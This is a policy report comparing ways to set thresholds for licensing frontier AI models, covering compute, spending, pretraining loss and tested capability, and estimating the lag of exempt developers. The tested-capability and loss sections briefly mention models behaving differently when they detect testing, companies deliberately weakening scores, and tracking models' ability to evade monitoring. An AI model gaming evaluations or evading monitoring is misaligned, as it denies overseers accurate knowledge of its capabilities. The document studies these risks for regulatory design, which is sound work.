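A licensing threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would still exempt some frontier models. McCandlish blamed reliance on that number when an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, fell outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's frontier AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Other companies keep their compute secret, so outsiders cannot check that comparison. Still, a company that only wanted lighter regulation would have little reason to ask for a lower threshold.

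A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run would miss even more models as compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵, low enough to cover a Claude model trained with, say, 8 × 10²⁵. Once any developer completes a run of 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 10²⁶ and exempts all the models below 10²⁶ that Kaplan described. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it would go from Grok-3's size to 10²⁷ in about seven months. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, so on that trend the exemption would have been in place before Anthropic released any of its 2026 models. Another company's larger run would have exempted Anthropic from needing a licence for some of the most capable models in the world.

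McCandlish also expects AI systems to do more of the research into algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. In that case, a compute threshold set relative to the frontier would barely rise while the models above and below it improved quickly.

Effective compute would, in principle, correct for better methods. If Anthropic's methods yielded five times as much capability per operation as those of the developer with the largest run, Anthropic's model of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 4 × 10²⁶. But to learn that factor, the regulator would have to compare the two companies' finished models or inspect methods that both guard closely. A company could estimate the factor from its previous model, but a new method can change the factor from one run to the next.

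Most developers still lack the compute to reach the frontier. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods from 2026 are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer using the new methods would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match that model. Regulators can therefore use a compute threshold to separate companies with enormous data centres from everyone else, but not to rank the leading companies reliably.

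### Computing at the time of use

A count of training operations also leaves out the computing a model does when someone uses it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It does better on many tasks when given more time to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1 performed significantly better than any other frontier model, particularly in mathematics and coding, and that the much smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models there. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding.

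A model's training compute is fixed by the time its developer releases it, but its performance now depends partly on how much each user spends on an answer. Users can also run many copies at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A licence for data centres, such as the one ControlAI proposes, would cover this kind of use because it depends on how fast the chips are, regardless of what they are doing, but a regulator could not tell from it which models to worry about.

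Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing frontier AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable models, while companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. He also saw growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. That part of his warning has not held up, because pretraining improved faster in 2026 than before. But reasoning models still do much of their computation after training, and a training threshold does not count it.

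### A developer's spending or revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide whom to regulate by how much a developer spends, rather than by the properties of its models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development (R&D) for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Once a company is covered, the rules can apply to everything it does at the frontier, including how it trains, tests and guards its models. The proposal does not specify how strict those rules should be, so a licence is one of several possibilities. Ball has since worked at the White House science office and at OpenAI.

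Such a trigger avoids arguments over what counts as training, and it would cover Anthropic whatever the size of its training runs. A regulator can learn a company's spending from its accounts, and its plans for the year from its budget, without predicting what any particular model will be able to do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the danger does not come from a single model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing an important algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It might also own a highly capable autonomous agent that knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has the missing knowledge. Testing either model alone could miss the risk of using them together.

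They compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so US regulators supervise the bank as a whole. A manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a drug riskier once it has left the factory, so regulators can approve drugs individually. Frontier AI is more like banking in this respect, because a developer keeps running, changing and defending its models after release.

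The main argument against a spending trigger is that a small company might build a dangerous model. Kaplan's disclosure shows that a trigger based on the company catches models that a compute threshold misses, but it also suggests that good methods can replace some spending. A firm with a $200 million budget and an unusually efficient algorithm would need no licence under a billion-dollar trigger, and neither would a firm that distils someone else's model.

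How much this matters depends on the purpose of the licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to cover the few companies at the frontier, which they put at five to ten in the United States in 2025, and leave start-ups alone. A rising licensing threshold has the same purpose and leaves the same risk from developers it doesn't cover. If the purpose is to control a particular dangerous capability wherever it appears, spending is a poor measure.

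A dollar figure also does not rise with the frontier by itself. A company that spends $125 million a year and doubles its budget annually reaches $1 billion after three years, even if the leaders' budgets have grown faster. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the trigger to need changing much less often than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models, and they think legislators would find the changes easier to follow. A legislature could also set the trigger at a fraction of the largest budget in the industry, such as one tenth, but it would then need comparable R&D spending figures for every company.

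Companies could try to stay under the threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries or by booking some of it as ordinary product development. A law can treat related companies as one, as financial rules often do. It is harder to audit a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download and has no business in the country.

Revenue is easier to audit than R&D spending, but less closely related to the danger. A well-funded laboratory could use a powerful model internally for years without selling anything. A revenue threshold would exempt it, even though it might be further ahead than companies that sell their models.

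### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text, before reinforcement learning. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its average loss is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

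Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Lower values of both are better. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.69 to about 50%.

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in an essay on using the measure for safety. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). It was falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February 2026 it has been falling by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

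Pachocki's proposed common limits would be based on loss and other measurements. One milestone he suggests for going beyond a limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his expectation that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. A model family would go from a loss of 0.8 to 0.7 in about eight months at the recent pace, compared with four and a half years at the old one. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki gives no value or start date for the first limit.

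Such a limit is a capability ceiling, but a government could also use loss to set a licensing threshold, requiring permission for any model whose loss falls below a certain value. Loss has an advantage over compute because better pretraining methods lower it even when compute stays the same. Researchers can also forecast loss fairly well before a run and measure it before reinforcement learning begins, earlier than they could test the finished model.

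#### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one company divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 300, their average losses are 1.5 and 1.0, so the second model looks much closer to the limit although it is no better.

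Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same passage. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset. OpenAI's figures come from private code, so nobody else can reproduce them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4 and that the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because the sample of code is small.

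#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, but he objected to basing a limit on loss because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives his examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

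Anthropic's models show the same pattern. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic obtained these scores under different test settings, so they are not perfectly comparable. But gaps of 10 to 15 points between models with nearly the same loss are hard to explain by test settings alone, especially since OpenAI designed o1 to gain its advantage after pretraining.

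The discrepancy is larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5. A licensing threshold that stayed a fixed distance from the best loss would therefore have exempted GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at almost the same time, despite the progress OpenAI made between them.

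Kaplan also objects that a company could very easily make its loss worse on purpose without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite on text where the letter appears, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that had an ordinary technical reason for training on a different objective, which happened to raise its loss. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities.

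Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit counts only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A licensing threshold based on loss would create a weaker version of the same incentive, since a company could stop pretraining just short of the threshold and avoid applying for a license.

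Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall capability would have caught o3. Tracking the speedup in research would give some warning of the kind of algorithmic progress that made 10²⁶ FLOP a poor threshold. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal processes would take part in this work.

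Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support a loss limit despite its faults but think other ways of slowing AI would work better. They worry that companies under a limit would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump quickly towards the level it would have reached without the limit. Somebody could also steal or leak the unused methods. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a loss limit would come too late to prevent one.

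### Tested capability

Tests of a finished model come closest to measuring the dangers that licensing is meant to control. They reflect gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning, and a regulator can choose tests for particular dangers, such as a model's ability to find flaws in software. Because the results come only after training, they can support a licence to release a model but not a licence to train one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

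A test score depends on how the testers run the model. A reasoning model scores lower if it has only a few seconds per question, so the regulator has to specify the time, tools and number of attempts. Even then the score is imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold were 155, the regulator could not be confident whether that model needed a licence.

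Companies could deliberately get poor results by testing a model without its best tools. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and Pachocki expects such awareness to increase as loss falls. Ball and Ramakrishnan identify a more basic problem. If rules start to apply once a model shows a dangerous property, developers have a reason not to look for one. Requiring every large developer to run the same tests would reduce this temptation, but the law would then need another measure to decide which developers count as large.

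A threshold set at a fixed score does not rise as the best models improve, and a schedule for raising it can quickly go out of date. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before. A rule that exempts any model more than a set number of points below the best one would adjust automatically. It would also avoid the problem with Anthropic's models, because it would use their scores instead of their compute. To apply the rule before training, the regulator would have to rely on a forecast of the model's score and check it when the model was finished.

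SB 1047 included a clause of this kind in May 2024. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any model that could "reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators wanted the clause to cover efficient models in later years. It would have covered a frontier Claude model of 2026 trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because such a model easily outperforms one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. But the performance standard was fixed at the 2024 level, so the clause would have covered more and more developers as methods improved. Legislators removed the clause after objections that the bill would stifle innovation.

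### What the laws use

The European Union and three US states have laws aimed at the most capable general-purpose models, and all four rely on training compute to identify those models. None of the laws requires a licence. The state laws centre on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are a developer's written plans for managing severe risks (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 leaves companies to design and disclose their own safety practices but gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The EU's AI Act also requires testing, but a developer does not need official approval before training or releasing a model.

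The table also includes a federal draft, and two older measures because they had more elaborate provisions for changing their thresholds. Legislators or officials can raise or lower any of the thresholds in the table.

| Law or proposal | Status | Line | Who can change it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk | European Commission | When technical developments make it necessary |
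| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; strictest duties only for developers with revenue of at least $500 million | State legislature | Reassessment every year |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Same as California since March 2026 | State legislature | By amendment, as in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Same as California | State legislature | By amendment |
| Great American AI Act | Bipartisan draft in the US House | Same as California | Congress | By amendment, if enacted |
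| Biden's executive order of 2023 | No longer in force | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Department of Commerce | Regularly, as needed |
| California SB 1047, final version | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million in compute | A state agency for the FLOP figure, the legislature for the cost | Agency could set a new figure from 2027 |

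Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for these numbers. The Biden administration chose 10²⁶ in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, and the states and the House draft then copied the figure. She worries mainly that the threshold will cover too many models, since Epoch AI forecasts more than 200 above it by 2030. Anthropic's disclosure shows that it can also cover too few. An efficient developer may train a frontier model without reaching the threshold, even though a less efficient one may cross it with a mediocre model.

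#### The EU's presumption

The EU's threshold is a fixed number, but a developer above it can avoid the extra duties by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This becomes easier to show for a model of any given size as the most advanced models improve. The Act therefore already contains something close to a threshold set relative to those models, but each developer has to make its own case, so the Commission cannot count on its caseload shrinking automatically.

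The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users, among other things. It can therefore designate an unusually efficient model that a purely numerical rule would miss. The law also explicitly lets the Commission amend the threshold to account for better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it, and more efficient hardware, which lets more developers do large training runs.

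#### How the US lines move

In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law each year, but only the legislature can make them, so a threshold that had to keep up with fourfold annual growth would need a new act every year. SB 1047 would have let an agency reset the compute figure, and Biden's order let the Department of Commerce choose the technical conditions as well as the number.

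SB 1047's final version also required a model to cost more than $100 million in compute to be covered. This condition would have spared some small developers, and the amount of compute it allowed would have risen automatically as computing got cheaper. At 2023 prices, $100 million bought roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. If prices halved every two years, it would buy 4 × 10²⁶ after four years, so a developer could train a model with four times as much compute without being covered. Over the same four years, the largest training run would grow 256-fold at the rate of recent years, leaving the threshold far behind.

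New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar $100 million condition and also explicitly covered distilled models, which are trained to copy a stronger model. The amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. New York's threshold is now simpler and matches those of California and Illinois, but it no longer rises as computing gets cheaper.

Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ is less drastic than it sounds because of California's revenue condition. If the strictest duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, lowering the compute threshold covers more of those companies' models without imposing the same duties on start-ups. The law would then identify large developers by their revenue and use compute mainly to exclude their small models. This is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want, except that a rich laboratory without sales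 would still avoid the strictest rules.

Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests a similar option, in which Congress writes a general definition into law and an agency fills in the technical details, since an agency can revise them faster than Congress can.

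US courts have made such revisions riskier. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Refusing a company permission to train its next model could well be such a decision. A statute that creates a rising threshold would therefore be safer in court if it set out the formula, or stated plainly that officials may change the threshold and for what reasons.

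#### Federal bills that would require permission

The Great American AI Act follows the states' definition, but the MONITOR Act and the Ban Superintelligence Act, neither of which has become law, come closer to licensing. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which could be based on tests of the finished model rather than on compute. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a permit for training, which has to be based on compute, company size or a forecast.

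The leading companies have also made commitments directly to the White House. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman says AI laboratories agreed under the White House Accords to establish standards and best practices for safety, and he suggests loss could become part of that work. Such an agreement counts as a licence, even an informal one, only if the government can stop a company that fails to meet the standards.

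## How long the lag would be

If a licensing threshold is set at one tenth of the leaders' training compute, developers who stay below it would trail the leaders by about a year at recent rates of progress. A two-year lag would require a threshold less than 1/200 of the compute used in the leaders' largest runs, and many more companies would need licences. These figures come from a simple formula original to this report, not a published forecast, and they depend on growth rates that researchers can only estimate roughly.

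### Working out the lag

Exempt developers trail the leaders because they use less compute and may learn of better methods late. If the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and their algorithmic efficiency sixfold, their effective compute, the product of the two, grows 24-fold a year.

An exempt developer at a one-tenth threshold has a tenth of the leaders' compute. If its methods are half a year old, they are also less efficient by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Its effective compute is then about 1/24 of the leaders', which puts it where they were a year ago.

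The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let g be the yearly growth factor of the leaders' compute and a the yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency. The threshold is at 1/k of the leaders' compute, and exempt developers use methods that are D years old. The leaders then have k × a^D times as much effective compute as a developer at the threshold, and they multiply their own by g × a every year. The lag L is the number of years they take to cover that distance, so (g × a)^L = k × a^D. Taking natural logarithms (ln) gives

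L = (ln k + D ln a) / (ln g + ln a).

With g = 4, a = 6, k = 10 and D = 0.5, the lag L is one year. If new methods reach everyone at once, D is zero and L falls to about nine months.

A two-year lag would require a threshold at about 1/235 of the leaders' compute. The leaders grow 24 × 24 = 576-fold in two years. Half-year-old methods account for a factor of 2.45, so the difference in compute has to supply the remaining 576 / 2.45, or about 235.

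The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, and that an exempt developer trains its own model from scratch and goes right up to the threshold.

### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why exempt developers may not catch up even though training costs fall every year. It examines how much performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training compute, which improves as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

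This improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that a given budget can buy, so the leaders advance too (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets. The large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. The company and eventually the individual can do so later, but by then the large investor's models are far ahead. The leaders therefore discover each new capability, including dangerous ones, before others do, as long as everyone gets the same improvements.

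In the formula, a better method that everyone adopts at once raises the effective compute of leaders and followers by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at k. Faster progress still shortens the lag, because the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of k in less time.

Pilz and colleagues then drop their simplifying assumptions, and most of the changes favour the leaders. Large investors have raised their budgets much faster than others. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4 by 2023. Leaders also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4. New methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery by other companies, and employees changing jobs. These all take time, so D is probably above zero.

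Followers catch up where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field gains little by improving further. A legal ceiling on capability would also let followers catch up, because it would stop leaders from advancing.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers disagree widely about a, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The value of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, it uses families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Within a family, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Frontier models improved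 by 0.297 points a year more than their extra compute could explain. To get that yearly gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

The figure is uncertain because Ho and colleagues based it on only three Llama families. The first two give gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the uncertainty range runs from 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

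Most other estimates are broadly similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 3.2-fold, derived from the falling price of running open-weight models after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold when all training compute is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy".

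The lowest figure, an efficiency gain of 1.57-fold a year, comes from Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data contributed more than better recipes. The figure is probably too low for the frontier, because the experiment left out reinforcement learning and text written by other models. Its largest run also used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of times less than a frontier run.

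Estimates of compute growth vary much less. Epoch AI (2026) finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The table uses g = 5 and assumes that exempt developers' methods are half a year old.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the estimate | Lag with the threshold at one tenth | Threshold needed for a two-year lag |
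|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Dwarkesh | 15 months | 1/49 of the leaders' compute |
| 3.2-fold | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 12 months | 1/145 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 12 months | 1/200 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 11 months | 1/367 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 11 months | 1/790 |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, upper end | 9 months | 1/8,800 |

With a one-tenth threshold, the lag stays between 9 and 15 months across all these estimates. It varies so little because faster progress shortens the time the leaders take to cover a tenfold difference in compute, but also increases the disadvantage exempt developers have from using half-year-old methods.

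The threshold needed for a two-year lag, however, varies by a factor of about 180. A legislature that wanted a two-year lag could not simply write a fraction into law, and would have to tell the regulator to measure the lag and adjust the threshold to match.

### Whether small developers get the same gains

The formula also assumes that a new method helps small and large developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against this. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took individual innovations out of a small model, retrained it, and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

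Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced the LSTM. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, most of it from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. They conclude that developers with the most compute have gained a factor of tens of thousands from algorithms, while small developers have gained about as much from algorithms as from better hardware.

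The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models that all use one improved kind of transformer. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when compared with an ordinary transformer. The lag depends on how much an exempt developer gains from a new method at its own scale, where a method that brings a sixfold gain at the frontier may bring a much smaller one.

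In the extreme case, all progress comes from using the same methods with more compute. An exempt developer can then match an earlier frontier model only by using as much compute as that model did, and the formula simplifies to L = ln k / ln g. At fourfold annual growth, a threshold of one tenth gives a lag of 20 months, and a threshold of one sixteenth gives a lag of two years.

The extreme case is unlikely. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions rely on extrapolating across five more orders of magnitude. It adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. Kaplan disclosed that some frontier Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which also suggests that methods matter apart from scale. But some dependence on scale seems likely, so a one-tenth threshold may well give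 a lag somewhat longer than a year.

### If the leaders' compute grows more slowly

If the leaders' compute stopped growing, g would be 1 and the formula would become L = ln k / ln a + D. With a one-tenth threshold, sixfold algorithmic progress and half-year-old methods, the lag would eventually rise from 12 months to 21. The exempt developers would still have about 24 times less effective compute than the leaders. The lag would be longer only because the leaders, relying on better methods alone, would take more time to improve by that factor.

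Growth in training compute is more likely to slow than to stop. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, leading developers' training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, but runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

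Chip supply may also come to limit how fast the leading companies can grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's total computing capacity. Once the leading companies use most of that capacity, they can only grow about as fast as chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the leaders' training compute grew at that rate, a one-tenth threshold would give a lag of 14 months.

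Slower compute growth could also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues expect this if the most valuable methods help, or become noticeable, only at large scale. If compute stopped growing and efficiency only doubled each year, the lag under a one-tenth threshold would be almost four years.

### Fixed and rising thresholds

So far the threshold has risen with the leaders' compute, which keeps k and therefore the lag constant. If the threshold is fixed and developers obey it, k grows by a factor of g every year and the lag grows by ln g / (ln g + ln a) years. With fourfold annual compute growth and sixfold annual algorithmic progress, the lag grows by 0.44 years, or about five months, each year. If a fixed threshold started at one tenth of the leaders' compute, with a lag of one year, the lag would reach two years after about two years and three months.

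Under a fixed threshold, the leaders' newest capabilities would also take longer to reach exempt developers than the current lag suggests. On the day the threshold took effect, exempt developers would be where the leaders were 12 months before. But they would need 21 months to reach the level the leaders had reached that day, because they could not add compute and would have to wait for better methods. Under a rising threshold, both periods would be 12 months.

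### A projection for developers without new chips

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), projected a longer lag for a different group, developers (mainly in China) whom US export controls might cut off from better chips. It expected them to take two to three years to match each frontier model.

CNAS extrapolated from GPT-4, which it estimated had taken 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $50 million to train in 2022. Its main assumptions were:

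- The leaders' training compute doubles every 7 months.
- The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years.
- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, and everyone can use the better algorithms.
- Restricted developers never get a better chip than those of 2020, but can buy and connect as many old ones as they can pay for.

On these assumptions, restricted developers would pay about ten times as much as the leaders for the same training run by 2027. CNAS expected that they could not afford this and would have to wait for better algorithms to bring the cost down. If algorithms cut the cost 2.7-fold a year, offsetting a tenfold penalty would take 2.3 years, which fits the projected lag of two to three years. At the sixfold rate given by Ho and colleagues, it would take 1.3 years.

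Some of the cost figures in the report are too low for developers in this position. CNAS projects that matching a 2026 frontier model would cost them over $10 billion at first but only about $50 million by 2030, and it attributes the entire drop to better algorithms. If costs halve every 8.4 months, $10 billion falls to about $190 million in four years. Reaching $50 million would also require cheaper hardware, which the scenario rules out for these developers. The two-to-three-year projection does not depend on this example.

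The projection can't be applied directly to a licensing threshold, because the developers it covers face a different limit. CNAS's restricted developers have old chips but can spend as much as a leader once did. Developers exempt from licensing can buy the newest chips but have to keep their training runs below the threshold. Both groups need better algorithms to catch up, so both lags would be shorter if algorithms improved faster than CNAS assumed.

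CNAS also considered what would happen if the US government left its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. It expected frontier models to reach 10²⁸ FLOP by the late 2020s. Developers limited to 10²⁶ FLOP would then need about five more years to match them, or about two and a half if algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year.

### Few licences or a long lag

A threshold close to the frontier covers few developers, but it lets exempt models get close to the frontier. The five invented developers from the earlier example illustrate this trade-off. After three years, the leader's largest run uses 6,400 units of compute. The next table gives the lag of the other four, again assuming fourfold compute growth, sixfold algorithmic progress and half-year-old methods.

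| Developer | Largest run | Lag behind the leader | Licence needed at one tenth (640 units)? | Licence needed at 1/235 (27 units)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2,560 | 7 months | Yes | Yes |
| C | 96 | 19 months | No | Yes |
| D | 81 | 20 months | No | Yes |
| E | 32 | 23 months | No | Yes |

To guarantee a two-year lag, the regulator would have to license all five developers, not only the leader and B, because C, D and E are also less than two years behind. A licence does not by itself slow a developer down. Once the regulator approved its application, C could carry on as before but would no longer count as unlicensed.

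The same happens with real figures. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. A threshold at one tenth of that would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one at 1/235 would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. At the hardware prices that CNAS projected for 2026, a run of that size costs less than $2 million. Many start-ups can afford that, and a rising threshold is supposed to exempt them from licensing.

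A government could instead try to lengthen the lag by slowing the spread of methods. Each extra year of delay adds nearly seven months to the lag. With the threshold at one tenth, methods would have to stay secret for about two and a quarter years to produce a two-year lag. A licence could require companies to guard their algorithms as well as their models, but other researchers could still make the same discoveries. CNAS notes that the open-source community can improve algorithms by experimenting on smaller models, even if the leading companies publish nothing.

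### Copying, theft and other omissions

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could shorten the lag considerably. At 24-fold growth a year, any method that cuts the compute an exempt developer needs by nine tenths shortens the lag by almost nine months. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A saving that large would more than cancel the 24-fold disadvantage of a developer at a one-tenth threshold.

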